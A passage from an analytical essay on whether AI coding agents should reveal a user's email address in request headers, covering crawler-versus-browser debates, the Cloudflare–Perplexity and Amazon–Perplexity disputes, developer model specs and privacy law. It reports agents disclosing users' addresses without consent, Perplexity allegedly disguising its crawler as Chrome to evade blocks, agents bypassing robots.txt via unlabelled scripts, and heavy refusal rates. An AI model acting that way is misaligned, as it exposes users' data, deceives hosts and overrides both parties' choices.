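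*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, recommends measuring leaks alongside usefulness and the burden on users, because an agent could avoid every leak by doing nothing. GPT-5.4 leaked on only 18.8% of the tasks set by Goel and Gurevych, partly because it refused 41.9% of them. It leaked on 32.4% of the tasks it attempted.

Jane sometimes wants the agent to use her address, whether to register her for a service, fill in a job application, label her commits with the address she has chosen, get Crossref's higher limits, or let the SEC reach her. An agent that can't read or send the address would have to leave the job unfinished or put in something else. Under the strict instruction from Cheong and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 filled required travel-booking fields with placeholders such as "N/A", and all of those bookings failed.

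For some of these tasks, the address could reach the host without passing through the model. Anthropic already handles GitHub credentials this way in cloud sessions. The real credential never enters the virtual machine where the agent works, and a proxy adds it to requests on their way to GitHub. A similar proxy could add Jane's chosen contact address only to requests to the SEC. On her laptop, the proxy would have to decrypt her HTTPS traffic, as McCanna's test proxy did, which creates its own privacy risk. It also wouldn't help with a cover letter or CV, where the address is part of the text she wants the model to write.

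## Is a coding agent a crawler or a user's browser?

Whether Jane's agent should give the SEC an address depends partly on whether the agent is a kind of browser or a kind of crawler. Under RFC 9110, robots should send a contact address, but no client should send one that its user hasn't configured. If the agent is a browser, it can leave the address out. If it is a crawler, the SEC can fairly expect to reach someone, and Jane should choose the address. Several companies have been arguing over how to classify agents since 2025, though mostly in disputes about robots.txt and blocking rather than email addresses.

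### The case for each view

Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and the Comet browser, holds that a program working for a person isn't a bot in the usual sense. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* quotes the company as saying that user-driven agents "only fetch content when a real person requests something specific" and use it immediately to answer that person's question. On this view, websites should treat the agent as they would treat its user, and since they don't ask people with browsers for an email address, they have no reason to ask the agent for one.

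The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a fuller case in a court brief with Mozilla and three other organisations. Its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) treats Perplexity's software as a tool people use to reach the web. It argues that website owners could harm competition if the law let them decide which tools their visitors may use. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a separate brief on the same side.

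Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites and sells them tools for blocking bots, takes the opposite view. In an August 2025 company blog post, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues write that any well-meaning crawler should identify itself honestly, provide contact information in case something goes wrong, keep to rate limits and obey robots.txt. They apply these rules to Perplexity-User, the client Perplexity uses for its users' questions, so they evidently don't exempt a program because a person asked for the page.

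Neither view works as a general rule, because how much the program does after the person has asked, and whether anyone is watching, matter more to the host. Almost every crawler runs because a person asked it to, including the ones that annoyed Koster in 1993, so if a person's request were a sufficient excuse, it would excuse them all. But an automated request can also burden a host less than a browser does. When curl downloads a web page, it requests one file, whereas a browser usually also fetches the page's images, style sheets and scripts.

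### What the main developers document

In its documentation, Google defines a crawler as a program that automatically discovers and scans websites, whereas a fetcher acts like the download program wget and typically makes a single request on behalf of a user. The comparison is apt because wget can do both jobs. It can download one file or follow links through a whole site, and by default it obeys robots.txt only when it follows links.

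The table compares the clients that four developers use to fetch pages at a user's request. Perplexity's position on robots.txt comes from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*, and its User-Agent comes from Cloudflare's 2025 post.

| Developer | Name in the User-Agent | Does it follow robots.txt? | What the User-Agent reveals about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
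| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply" | Nothing |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | Yes | Nothing |
| Google | Google-Agent | Generally not | Nothing |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | Generally not | Nothing |

The headers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity link to a page about the client. Anthropic's standard header gives a role address instead, and Claude Code's version links to the company's general support site. In each case, a site owner with a complaint can contact the company. Anthropic asks site owners to write from an email address at the domain they are asking about. At the SEC, by contrast, the visitor gives an address and the SEC writes to it.

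Three of the developers exempt a fetch from robots.txt because a user requested it, while Anthropic calls Claude-User a robot and says it follows the file. Anthropic also says its bots won't try to get past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep programs out. It has a separate name, Claude-Agent, for the browsers it hosts to carry out users' tasks.

OpenAI has moved towards the browser view. When Corral and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2025, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file disallowed access. OpenAI has since changed its documentation to say that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user initiates the action, which is also Perplexity's reason. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* describes this as the end of robots.txt compliance for that client, but the wording leaves OpenAI free to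 follow the file or ignore it.

These policies cover only requests that carry the developer's own label, and a coding agent can send requests without it. Claude Code's WebFetch tool sends the Claude-User header, and a site owner can disallow that name in robots.txt. If the model instead runs curl under the name "revenue-script", the owner's rule for Claude-User doesn't apply. curl never reads robots.txt, and a Python script reads it only if the model writes code to do so. If Jane asked the same question twice, the agent could use WebFetch and obey robots.txt the first time, then use a script without the developer's label the second time.

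### Did Perplexity disguise its crawler?

Corral and colleagues began investigating after customers complained that Perplexity could still read their sites. The customers had disallowed Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared clients, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User.

Cloudflare bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, put content on them, disallowed all bots in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared clients. It then asked Perplexity's search engine about the domains, and the search engine answered with details of their content. When the declared client was blocked, Cloudflare logged requests from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. These requests came from IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range, and the addresses changed in response to blocks.

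Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's declared client made 20 to 25 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network and that the disguised one made 3 to 6 million. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

Perplexity replied that Cloudflare couldn't tell a helpful assistant from a malicious scraper. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for up to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a separate company that provides browsers for AI agents. The upper end of the estimate of disguised traffic was also 6 million, so if Perplexity is right, the whole estimate could be wrong.

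The experiment with new domains is harder to dismiss because it didn't depend on those totals. Perplexity could describe the pages only if someone had fetched them, and Cloudflare had blocked the clients that Perplexity admitted to. Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* observes that Perplexity's reply reframed the core accusation without disputing it.

But Perplexity had a point that these were user-directed fetches, since Cloudflare's staff typed in questions about particular websites. The experiment doesn't show that Perplexity was secretly copying whole sites. The two companies could reasonably disagree about whether robots.txt covers user-directed fetches. Posing as Chrome after a host has refused a request is much harder to defend, because the new header is meant to keep the host from noticing that the same client is back.

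A coding agent could easily do the same on a small scale. If the SEC rejects Jane's script, the agent can paste in a browser's User-Agent, and the download may well work. This protects her email address, but it gives the SEC false information about the software as well as no contact. The agent can leave out her address without disguising the script as a browser.

### Amazon's suit over Comet

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in Assistant can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reports Amazon's allegation that Perplexity had disguised Comet as a human user to get around technical barriers. Amazon wanted the Assistant to have a recognisable User-Agent and, according to SCC Online, said this would let Amazon block it. That gives developers a reason not to identify their agents. Perplexity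 said Amazon was trying to suppress a rival product that undermined its advertising.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order about a week later and threw it out on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains the appeals court's reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court read "whoever" as a person or an organisation, and considered Perplexity's Assistant a tool. It then had to decide whether Perplexity or the user was accessing the computer.

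The answer depended on which computer contacted Amazon. The Comet browser runs on the user's machine and requests pages from Amazon in the ordinary way. Its Assistant takes screenshots of those pages, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions about where to click. Perplexity's servers don't contact Amazon. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help, so Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

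Claude Code on a laptop has much the same structure. The model runs on Anthropic's servers and sends a command to Jane's laptop, which contacts the SEC. By the court's reasoning, Jane would be the visitor. The analogy is weaker for a cloud session, where a machine managed by Anthropic makes the request. In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a provider that does enough for its users could cross an "undefined and currently invisible line" and become the legally relevant actor.

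The court limited its decision to Comet's dealings with Amazon under these hacking laws. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote. The decision doesn't settle who should put what in a User-Agent header.

If Jane is the visitor, she may also have to answer for the visit. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users, and Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against those users. He worries that people could run into serious legal trouble if they had to research whether they were allowed to use each site. That research would be hard for Jane, who may not know which hosts her coding agent has contacted, let alone their terms.

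In its latest ruling, on 10 September, the appeals court rejected another attempt by Amazon to keep Comet out (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon's amended complaint of 21 September relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). The judges decided on the record they had, so new evidence about how Comet works could change the outcome.

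Amazon had also just blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, partly because it didn't identify itself while browsing. Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should "operate openly" and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part.

In both disputes, the host wanted to know what software was visiting and which company was behind it. Amazon didn't need to ask for the customer's name, because the customer was logged in. A company can meet Cloudflare's demand for contact information with a role address. So even someone who fully accepts the crawler view needn't conclude that users should reveal their private addresses. Jane has a problem because she runs the script herself and has no company to put in the header.

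### Do agents follow the rules in practice?

Search Engine Journal reports figures for the first half of 2026 from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI companies for access. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had explicitly listed them. Across all the AI page-fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites, the figure was about 15%. It isn't clear whether that is a share of bots or of visits.

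TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the developer's policy, so its figures for ChatGPT-User mostly show OpenAI doing what its documentation allows. The same figures would be more damning for a client whose developer promises to obey robots.txt. TollBit also found that only 9% of the European sites disallowed Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, which means that many site owners haven't expressed an objection to it.

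The figures cover bots that TollBit could recognise. Agents that drive a real browser are harder to spot. *FP-Agent* (2026) tested seven of them and found that the browser's technical details did little to distinguish agents using the same browser, while typing, scrolling and mouse movements worked much better. A detector built on these findings caught all seven agents, while Cloudflare's caught one.

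When a coding agent fetches a page with curl, it doesn't type or scroll on the site, so the host can often tell that a program is visiting. But the host can't easily tell whether a programmer or a model wrote the command, or whether anyone is waiting for the result.

The Claude Code entry in the AI Agent Index, a public database hosted at MIT, shows how easily people overlook this. It identifies the agent by the names ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot, and cites Anthropic's promise to honour robots.txt. It also says site operators have reported periods of very heavy crawling and some apparent disregard of their preferences until new robots.txt rules took effect. The entry mentions that Claude Code can run shell commands, but doesn't connect this to identification. A host that relied on the entry would search its logs for "Claude" and miss the requests that contained users' email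 addresses.

Software libraries could close some of this gap. A coding agent could mark every command it starts, for instance with an environment variable (a setting that programs can read). A download library could then detect the mark and add "coding-agent" to the User-Agent. The host would learn that the client is a coding agent, but nothing about Jane. The tag would be missing whenever the model bypassed the library or overwrote the header. Developers might also hesitate to adopt it because it would make agents easier to block.

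### Four tests for a particular job

Since one agent can behave like a browser or a crawler, it makes more sense to classify each job than to classify the agent. Four questions help to do this:

- **How many requests does the job make?** A useful yardstick is whether a person with a browser could plausibly have opened the same pages in one sitting.
- **Is a person paying attention?** Someone who is waiting for the result can notice a fault and stop the program. If nobody is, the host needs another way to get it stopped.
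- **Will the job repeat?** A mistake in a one-off script ends when the script does, but a scheduled script makes it again the next night.
- **What happens to the data?** A page that the agent reads and discards resembles ordinary browsing. A growing copy of the host's database resembles crawling, and may raise questions about licences too.

Here is how three jobs compare:

| | Documentation lookup | Filing search | Nightly bulk download |
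|---|---|---|---|
| The job | Read one page about the SEC's data format | Find ten years of Amazon's revenue | Fetch figures for 500 companies at 2 a.m. |
| Requests | 1 | 6 | 500 a night, or 182,500 a year |
| Attention | Jane is waiting | Jane is waiting | Nobody is watching |
| Repetition | None | None | Every night |
| Storage | None beyond the session | A small table | A growing database |
| Closer to | A browser | A browser | A crawler |

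The documentation lookup is easy. The agent opens one page because Jane needs it, much as she would have done herself.

The filing search is harder to classify. Suppose the agent looks up Amazon's number in the SEC's index, opens the list of its filings and downloads four annual reports, each of which covers three years of revenue. It chooses later pages based on earlier ones, a little like a crawler following links, but a person would search the same way. Jane's agent also stops once it has the figures. The SEC's rate limit allows all six requests in one second, and Jane is there to notice if something goes wrong. Saving the table is no different from copying the numbers into a spreadsheet by hand.

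The nightly download is crawling, even though the agent already knows all 500 addresses and doesn't look for new pages. It would take only 50 seconds at the SEC's maximum rate, so the load may be modest. The stronger reason to want a contact is that the job can go wrong every night for months before Jane looks at it.

The tests can conflict. Downloading the daily copy of the crates.io database takes one request, and crates.io strongly prefers that to thousands of separate lookups. The number of requests suggests a browser, while repetition and storage suggest a crawler. Attention and repetition should usually count for more in deciding whether a host needs someone to contact, because they determine whether a fault will go unnoticed. Storage matters a great deal to a publisher that objects to copying, but it should count for least here because an email address in a header does little to settle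 that objection.

A large one-off job can still count as crawling. If Jane asked for every annual report since 2001 from every listed company, she might start the download and go to lunch. The agent can't be sure that she is watching and the host can't tell at all, but both can count requests, so in such cases the number of requests is a better guide to whether the job is crawling.

Claude Code's reported disclosures, one to crates.io and nine to the SEC, came from tasks that may have involved more requests than Jane's filing search. But those tasks seem closer to her search than to a nightly download, so the model was probably following a custom meant for crawlers while doing what a user would otherwise do in a browser.

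### When a session changes class

Jane's morning could start with the documentation lookup. Five minutes later she asks for Amazon's revenue, and the agent writes a script that makes six requests. She likes the table and asks for the same figures for every company in the S&P 500. The agent puts a loop around its script, and Jane makes coffee while it runs. When she comes back, she asks the agent to do this every night, and it adds the script to her laptop's scheduler.

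She has been talking to the same agent in the same session and probably thinks of all this as one piece of work. By the end, the script has become a crawler. The User-Agent that the agent wrote for six requests now goes out 500 times a night, and nobody will look at it again unless something prompts the agent to reconsider.

If the agent left out contact details at the start, which was reasonable for a short search, and doesn't add them for the nightly job, the SEC will have nobody to write to about that job. If Jane then provides an address for the job, the agent might keep sending it during documentation lookups on unrelated websites, where it serves no purpose.

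The agent is well placed to notice the change, because it writes the loop and sets the schedule. The host can only infer the change from its logs, perhaps after several nights. When the agent writes the loop or sets the schedule, it has a good opportunity to check the host's rules again and ask Jane whether she wants to be reachable, and at what address.

An agent's script can start behaving like a crawler without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the documentation site returns an error, and the script retries without a pause or a limit. One request could turn into thousands while Jane is reading something else. Under a rule based only on what she asked for, the script would still count as a browser, so the agent also needs to track what the script is doing.

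## How much should a host's request weigh against the user's anonymity?

The kind of job affects how badly a host needs someone to contact. How much privacy Jane, the user from the earlier examples, loses by becoming that contact depends mainly on what she was looking at and what else the host can connect with her address.

### What an email address adds to a log

Suppose the agent puts Jane's address in its request for Amazon's figures. A typical web server would record a line like this (the details are invented):

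```
203.0.113.24 - - [14/Oct/2026:21:47:12 -0400]
  "GET /api/xbrl/companyfacts/CIK0001018724.json HTTP/1.1"
  200 4210388 "-" "revenue-script/1.0 jane.doe@example.com"
```

The log line joins her email address to her IP address, the exact file and the time to the second. If Jane read other pages on the site that afternoon, staff can use the IP address to attach her name to those visits too, even if they didn't include her email address, unless other people share her connection. The visits identified this way could span weeks.

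Jane can't look at this log, and she doesn't know how long the SEC keeps it or who may search it. Under W3C's *Privacy Principles* (2025), people have a right to find out who has collected information about them and to erase it. But Jane can only write to hosts she knows about. The best record of where her address went is in Claude Code's transcripts, which don't last long.

For some users, the pages they request are more sensitive than their email address. A journalist might ask an agent to use a city's data portal to download records of every payment the city made to one contractor. The payments are public, but a request that includes the journalist's email address reveals to the city who is investigating and what the story is about, perhaps months before publication.

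An investor's reading can reveal which companies she is thinking of buying. Chen and colleagues could track what many large institutions read on EDGAR from IP addresses alone, but they probably could not have identified an analyst at a small fund who works from home. If her request headers included her email address, anyone with the full logs could identify her.

A contact email can also expose a pseudonymous developer. Someone might publish censorship-circumvention tools on crates.io under a made-up name and have an agent check the download counts every morning. Few other people would look up exactly those packages every day, so if the agent's requests include an account email containing the developer's real name, the log connects that name to the pseudonym.

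Even a request for a weather forecast can be revealing, because a request to MET Norway contains the coordinates of the place. A script that asks for the forecast at Jane's house every hour, with her email address in the header, gives the host her name and roughly where she lives.

In other cases, hardly anything is at stake. A company's build script might download public documentation and give the support address listed on the company's website. Jane's interest in Amazon's revenue isn't much more sensitive. She still loses the choice of who has her private address, but she probably wouldn't mind the SEC knowing that she looked up one of the world's largest companies.

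These cases are invented, and the reports about Claude Code include none like them. The only practical harm in those reports was scam email, and nobody has established that the headers caused it. The argument for caution is therefore that such a log makes cases like these possible, and that an agent usually can't tell whether its user is the analyst, the journalist or someone who doesn't mind.

### What the developers' rules imply

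Anthropic trains its models to follow the principles in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). The document distinguishes between principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, and third parties, whose interests it should consider. The principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products with its models, and the users. A host like the SEC is a third party.

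Claude should treat instructions in web pages, documents and command output as information rather than orders. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, for example, Claude should take into account that the email contains them but act on what its principals want. Similarly, when the SEC's website asks automated clients to declare a contact, Claude learns that the SEC wants one and that an anonymous script may fail.

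The host can still expect honesty. Askell and colleagues want Claude to "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone" it interacts with, although it may decline to reveal things. An agent that follows this can leave out Jane's address, but shouldn't invent one or pretend to be Chrome. A false header can mislead people as well as machines, because staff rely on headers when they decide whom to block or write to.

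Several of the constitution's tests for harm count against sending the address unprompted. Askell and colleagues hold Claude to a higher standard when it acts on its own judgement than when it follows instructions, just as they consider a financial adviser more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so at the client's request. They also consider whether a harm is reversible and whether the person consented. When Claude Code put account emails in headers, it did so without instructions or the users' consent, and nobody could take the addresses back.

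The same list includes how likely and how severe the harm is, and both are low for most users. The constitution also says that an unhelpful response isn't automatically safe, and it counts asking more questions than necessary during simple tasks as a fault. An agent that refused to download anything, or asked Jane about every header, would fall short too.

Because many people send Claude similar messages, Claude's constitution suggests imagining that 1,000 different users sent the same one, and choosing the response that works best as a policy. The exercise was designed for questions that might be dangerous to answer, but it also suits requests for a contact email in a header. Suppose that 1,000 people ask an agent for a company's filings, and that ten of them, to invent a number, have a serious reason to stay anonymous. If the agent always sends the account email, those ten permanently lose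 their anonymity to the host. If it always checks first, the other 990 have to answer a question they may find tedious. The second policy looks better, provided that the agent doesn't ask repeatedly.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) reaches a similar position by ranking instructions. Rules that nobody can override come first, then instructions from OpenAI, the application's developer and the user, in that order, and finally guidelines that context can override. Web pages and other tool outputs have no authority by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates to the document in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the ranking.

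The October edition clarified an exception that could help hosts. A model may sometimes treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority if this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The SEC's limit of ten requests a second easily meets both conditions, because Jane wants the download to work and running it more slowly does her no harm. The request for a contact also fits her intent if the download would otherwise fail, but giving out her private address is a side effect she may not have intended.

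OpenAI's rules for agents, added in September 2025, support the same conclusion. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including its costs, and should minimise and disclose irreversible actions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that agents have to fill in details the user left out, and that they should control real-world side effects as they do so. A User-Agent header is one such detail. However, because agreement can be implicit, one could argue that Jane may have agreed to more than she said.

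Both companies describe how they want their models to behave and admit that the models don't always behave that way. The Claude Code disclosures seem to be an example, since nothing in Anthropic's principles suggests that a website's rule should decide what happens to a user's address.

### What software owes the person who uses it

Standards bodies have been discussing whose interests software should favour for longer than AI developers have. In August 2020, the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the technical direction of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), published RFC 8890, *The Internet is for End Users*. In it, Nottingham explains the board's view that the IETF should favour end users when their interests conflict with those of other parties.

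RFC 8890 addresses people who write standards, not coding agents, but its account of the browser is useful here. A browser stands between a person and a website and limits what the website can get from the person's computer. Without such an intermediary, Nottingham writes, people would have to "trust a website completely with all information on your system" to use it. An agent that searches Jane's laptop for whatever a host asks for would put her in nearly that position.

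W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note by its architecture group, defines a user agent as software that interacts with websites on someone's behalf, explicitly including generative AI systems that perform automated actions for a user. On this definition, Jane's coding agent owes her the same duties a browser does, even when it runs a nightly job that a host would reasonably call crawling. W3C hasn't endorsed the note, which is from October, though W3C and its members have endorsed the *Privacy Principles*.

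The two documents describe four duties between them:

- **Protection** means limiting the data that websites receive. W3C's architecture group accepts that a browser reveals a stable IP address, because this is currently unavoidable, but regards sending an avoidable tracking cookie as a failure. An email address in a header is avoidable whenever the host accepts something else.
- **Discretion** means taking care over how personal data gets out. W3C distinguishes this from secrecy, so an agent can share an address and still be discreet.
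- **Honesty** means explaining what the software does. One of the note's examples of dishonesty is a program that persuades people to give account information to the browser, and then quietly uses it for other purposes such as tracking. Claude Code's use of the sign-in address looks similar, though Anthropic apparently didn't intend it.
- **Loyalty** means putting the user's interests before those of the developer and everyone else.

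A developer could have a reason to be disloyal to its users here, because hosts are less likely to block an agent whose users they can contact. The developer benefits when users identify themselves, while the users lose anonymity. There is no sign that this influenced Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026), a policy brief, proposes a duty of loyalty for companies that develop or deploy agents for consumers, especially in areas such as finance and healthcare. Forkast, a news site, reports that the brief focuses on conflicts such as affiliate fees, and that Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill in June 2026 with similar duties that users couldn't waive. Neither proposal is specifically about contact headers.

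W3C's principles allow software to send data that is necessary for the user's goals. If the SEC rejects scripts that don't declare a contact, sending some contact details is arguably necessary. The principles count more clearly against sending a private address when a role address or a web page would be enough.

W3C also suggests when to ask for permission. It calls a use of data "ancillary" if it mainly benefits someone other than the person the data describes. In one of its examples, someone reports a bug and wants the developers to be able to follow up, and W3C considers that an appropriate time to ask. A contact address for an automated download has much the same purpose.

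Hosts also have rights and duties under these principles. Ending a service because someone withholds essential data doesn't count as retaliation, so a host that needs a contact may turn Jane away. It is debatable whether a contact is essential for sending her one file, since the National Weather Service manages without one. A host that collects extra data to protect its service must take extra technical and legal measures to prevent other uses of that data. Other uses are hard to rule out if her address is stored in an ordinary access log next to a list of everything she read.

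W3C wants software to let people choose what they tell a website, even if they make it up, so a user may type a false name into a form. But an agent that invents an address on its own initiative would break Anthropic's honesty rule for its model.

### The case for the host

The people who run a server pay for it and can decide whom it serves. Nobody is entitled to unlimited free map searches from OpenStreetMap's volunteers. The SEC has a somewhat weaker claim to choose whom it serves, since companies have to file their reports so that the public can read them, but it still has to share limited capacity among its users. Owning the server gives a host good grounds to refuse a script, but it doesn't follow that the host is entitled to information about the person who ran it.

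A company with a support mailbox can easily meet a host's request for contact details. Jane can also type her address in two seconds, but that discloses it to the host, and more private alternatives take time to set up. A host's argument that its request is easy to meet is a better reason for the agent to ask Jane than to decide for her, because if giving the address is trivial for her, asking her about it is too.

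The appeal to good conduct is more persuasive. Free services survive because most users behave reasonably, and someone who takes free data should help keep the service running. An agent can do most of what that requires without revealing anyone's identity. It can stay well below the rate limit, save files instead of downloading them again, identify the software honestly, and stop after repeated errors.

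A contact address is for when all this fails and somebody can still do something about it. The host therefore has a much stronger claim to one for a nightly download than for Jane's six requests, but the contact doesn't have to be her private address.

Hosts can also point out that one user's anonymity may harm everyone else. An overloaded server is slow for all its users, and Wikimedia has tightened its limits partly because so much of its traffic is unidentified. A coding agent's habits matter more than a single programmer's because the same model writes headers for very many people. If the model never identified its users, hosts might restrict all anonymous scripts.

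This is partly a conflict between users, which RFC 8890 also covers. When end users' needs conflict, Nottingham recommends minimising the harm. He considers it a bad trade to improve the internet for some people at the risk of harming others elsewhere, and wants standards writers to avoid it if they can reach the goal another way. A rate limit is one alternative, since it protects other users directly, whether or not the host knows who Jane is.

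Scale is another reason not to send private addresses. If every coding agent sent them by default, ordinary server logs across the web would contain people's names and reading histories. Attackers would then have a reason to steal data from many small hosts, few of which have the staff to protect it.

### The case for the user

Jane's address is hers to give. Even if she has given it to fifty shops, she chose those shops, and her choice doesn't make the address available to everyone else. But an agent can also find addresses that aren't Jane's to give. Her work address may fall under her employer's security rules, and a colleague's address in the Git history belongs to someone who isn't using the agent. In those cases, Jane's approval might not be enough for the agent to share the address.

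The harm is also hard to undo, because the agent can't remove Jane's address from the host's log after sending it. If the agent leaves the address out and the download fails, it can ask Jane and try again, which takes a few minutes. It therefore makes sense to leave the address out and risk a failed download.

However, an agent needs more reason to ask before sharing a detail than that the disclosure can't be undone. Jane can't take back her IP address either, and nobody thinks an agent should ask before every connection. The host needs some IP address to reply to, and people broadly expect websites to receive one. Waiting for an answer can also cause harm. If a job stops at 2 a.m. because Jane is asleep, she may miss a deadline the next morning.

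Finally, the agent can decline to connect. This fully respects the host's condition, since the host doesn't have to serve an anonymous script, and it keeps Jane's address private. It works well if the information is easy to find elsewhere. Amazon, for example, publishes its annual reports on its own website. It works less well for the filings of 500 companies, for which EDGAR has no convenient free substitute. Jane then has to choose between the data and her anonymity, and only she knows how much each is worth to her.

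### Do the legal basis and wording of the request matter?

A host's claim can rest on anything from a statute to a habit among programmers. The table ranks these roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Basis of the claim | Example | What the host can fairly expect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A statute that requires a site to identify anyone who downloads certain software | Jane identifies herself or doesn't download it |
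| Terms that the user accepted | Jane registers for Frost and gets a client ID | Jane's scripts use the ID and follow the terms |
| Technical condition | The SEC's server rejects a script without a declared contact | Jane provides a contact or goes without access |
| Published request | Crossref offers higher limits to clients with an email address | Jane considers it if she wants the benefit |
| Custom | A programming guide recommends a From header, but the host doesn't mention one | Well-behaved software |

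A rule can have more than one basis, as the SEC's does. Passing a technical check doesn't show that an agent has met the host's request, because the server may accept any header in the right format. An agent could use a false address to get Jane the file, but the host would still lack the contact it wanted.

A legal duty to give an email address when downloading public data would be unusual. It is harder to say whether terms that Jane has never read can bind her, and American courts have reached different results on different facts. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit decided that a link to the terms on every page wasn't enough to bind a customer who had no other notice of them and had done nothing to show agreement.

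*Register.com v. Verio* (2004) had the opposite outcome. Verio's automated software queried a database of domain-name owners every day to find sales leads, and each reply came with terms that restricted the use of the data for marketing. The Second Circuit held that Verio had accepted those terms because it knew about them and kept taking the data.

Jane's situation falls between the two cases, because her agent may have read terms she hasn't seen. Most US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person was aware of what it did. A court might therefore hold Jane to terms her agent read before it continued, though it is unclear how courts will apply the law to coding agents.

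If the terms do bind Jane, they give the host a claim against her. The host could block her or, in a serious case, sue her. But the terms don't authorize the agent to decide how she will comply, and a term that requires "a contact" doesn't specify which one she must provide.

European law limits what some hosts may collect. The GDPR applies to MET Norway, for example, but not normally to a US agency serving an American user. Article 5 requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of processing it. The European Commission's guidance treats an address in the form name.surname@company.com as personal data, but not one like info@company.com. MET Norway's position that company email addresses aren't personal information is therefore sound for role addresses but doubtful for addresses that contain an employee's name.

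MET Norway could probably justify asking for a contact. The GDPR allows organisations to process personal data for a legitimate interest if the person's interests and rights don't outweigh it, and its recitals give network security as an example. A host would find it harder to justify insisting on a private email address when a web page would serve the same purpose. MET Norway doesn't insist on a private email address, so Jane has little reason to complain about its rule on data minimisation grounds.

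Minimisation binds the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data, so it doesn't stop Jane from giving out her own address either. It is less clear whether the developer of a coding agent counts as one of these organisations when the agent runs on the user's own laptop. The GDPR also lets people request a copy of their data and, in many cases, its deletion. Like the rights in W3C's principles, these rights are of little use to someone who doesn't know that a host has her address.

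### A condition of access isn't permission to disclose

A host controls access to its server, so the SEC may refuse every script that doesn't declare a contact. But its refusal doesn't authorise the agent to give out Jane's address, because Jane decides whether to share it.

Suppose a club copies the ID of everyone who comes in. Jane is parking the car while a friend waits at the door with her coat and wallet. The club may turn Jane away if she won't show her ID, but that doesn't entitle her friend to take out her ID and have it copied before she arrives. If he does, she has reason to be annoyed with him, but hardly with the doorman, who only applied the rule. Similarly, users whose addresses Claude Code sent to the SEC have a complaint against Anthropic rather than the SEC.

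If a condition of access authorised disclosure, any website could get any information by demanding it. A host could require a phone number, an employer's name or a private key, and the agent would have to search the laptop for it. If the agent should refuse to hand over the key, then a host's demand isn't enough to authorise disclosure. An email address is less dangerous to disclose than a key, so more users will agree to send it, but the agent still needs their agreement.

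This also settles how a model should read Anthropic's August instruction not to send the address unasked: only the user can do the asking.

W3C's architecture group says a user agent may help its user make a "credible commitment", a deliberate restriction that a page requires before it provides a service. Jane could make such a commitment by giving a contact address, so that the host can reach her if her script misbehaves. But the commitment has to be deliberate, it may restrict only her use of that service, and she must be able to leave and clear her data without further consequences. If the agent puts her address in a log without telling her, she hasn't made a deliberate commitment, and she probably can't leave and clear her data without further consequences.

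How much the host's request should weigh therefore depends on what the agent is deciding. The request is a very good reason to slow the script down, name the software honestly and tell Jane what the host wants. If she doesn't want to meet a firm condition, it is also a good reason not to use the site. It carries almost no weight as a reason to send her private address without her agreement, even if the host words it as a requirement.

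### Has the user already agreed by asking for the task?

Someone could accept the distinction and still think Jane has agreed. People who ask for a job to be done normally accept what it ordinarily involves. If Jane sends an assistant to collect a parcel, he may sign for it without phoning her. If she asks a travel agent to book a flight, the agent can give the airline her name. The SEC's rule is public and easy to satisfy, and thousands of programmers follow it. On this view, Jane authorised whatever EDGAR normally requires when she asked for figures from it.

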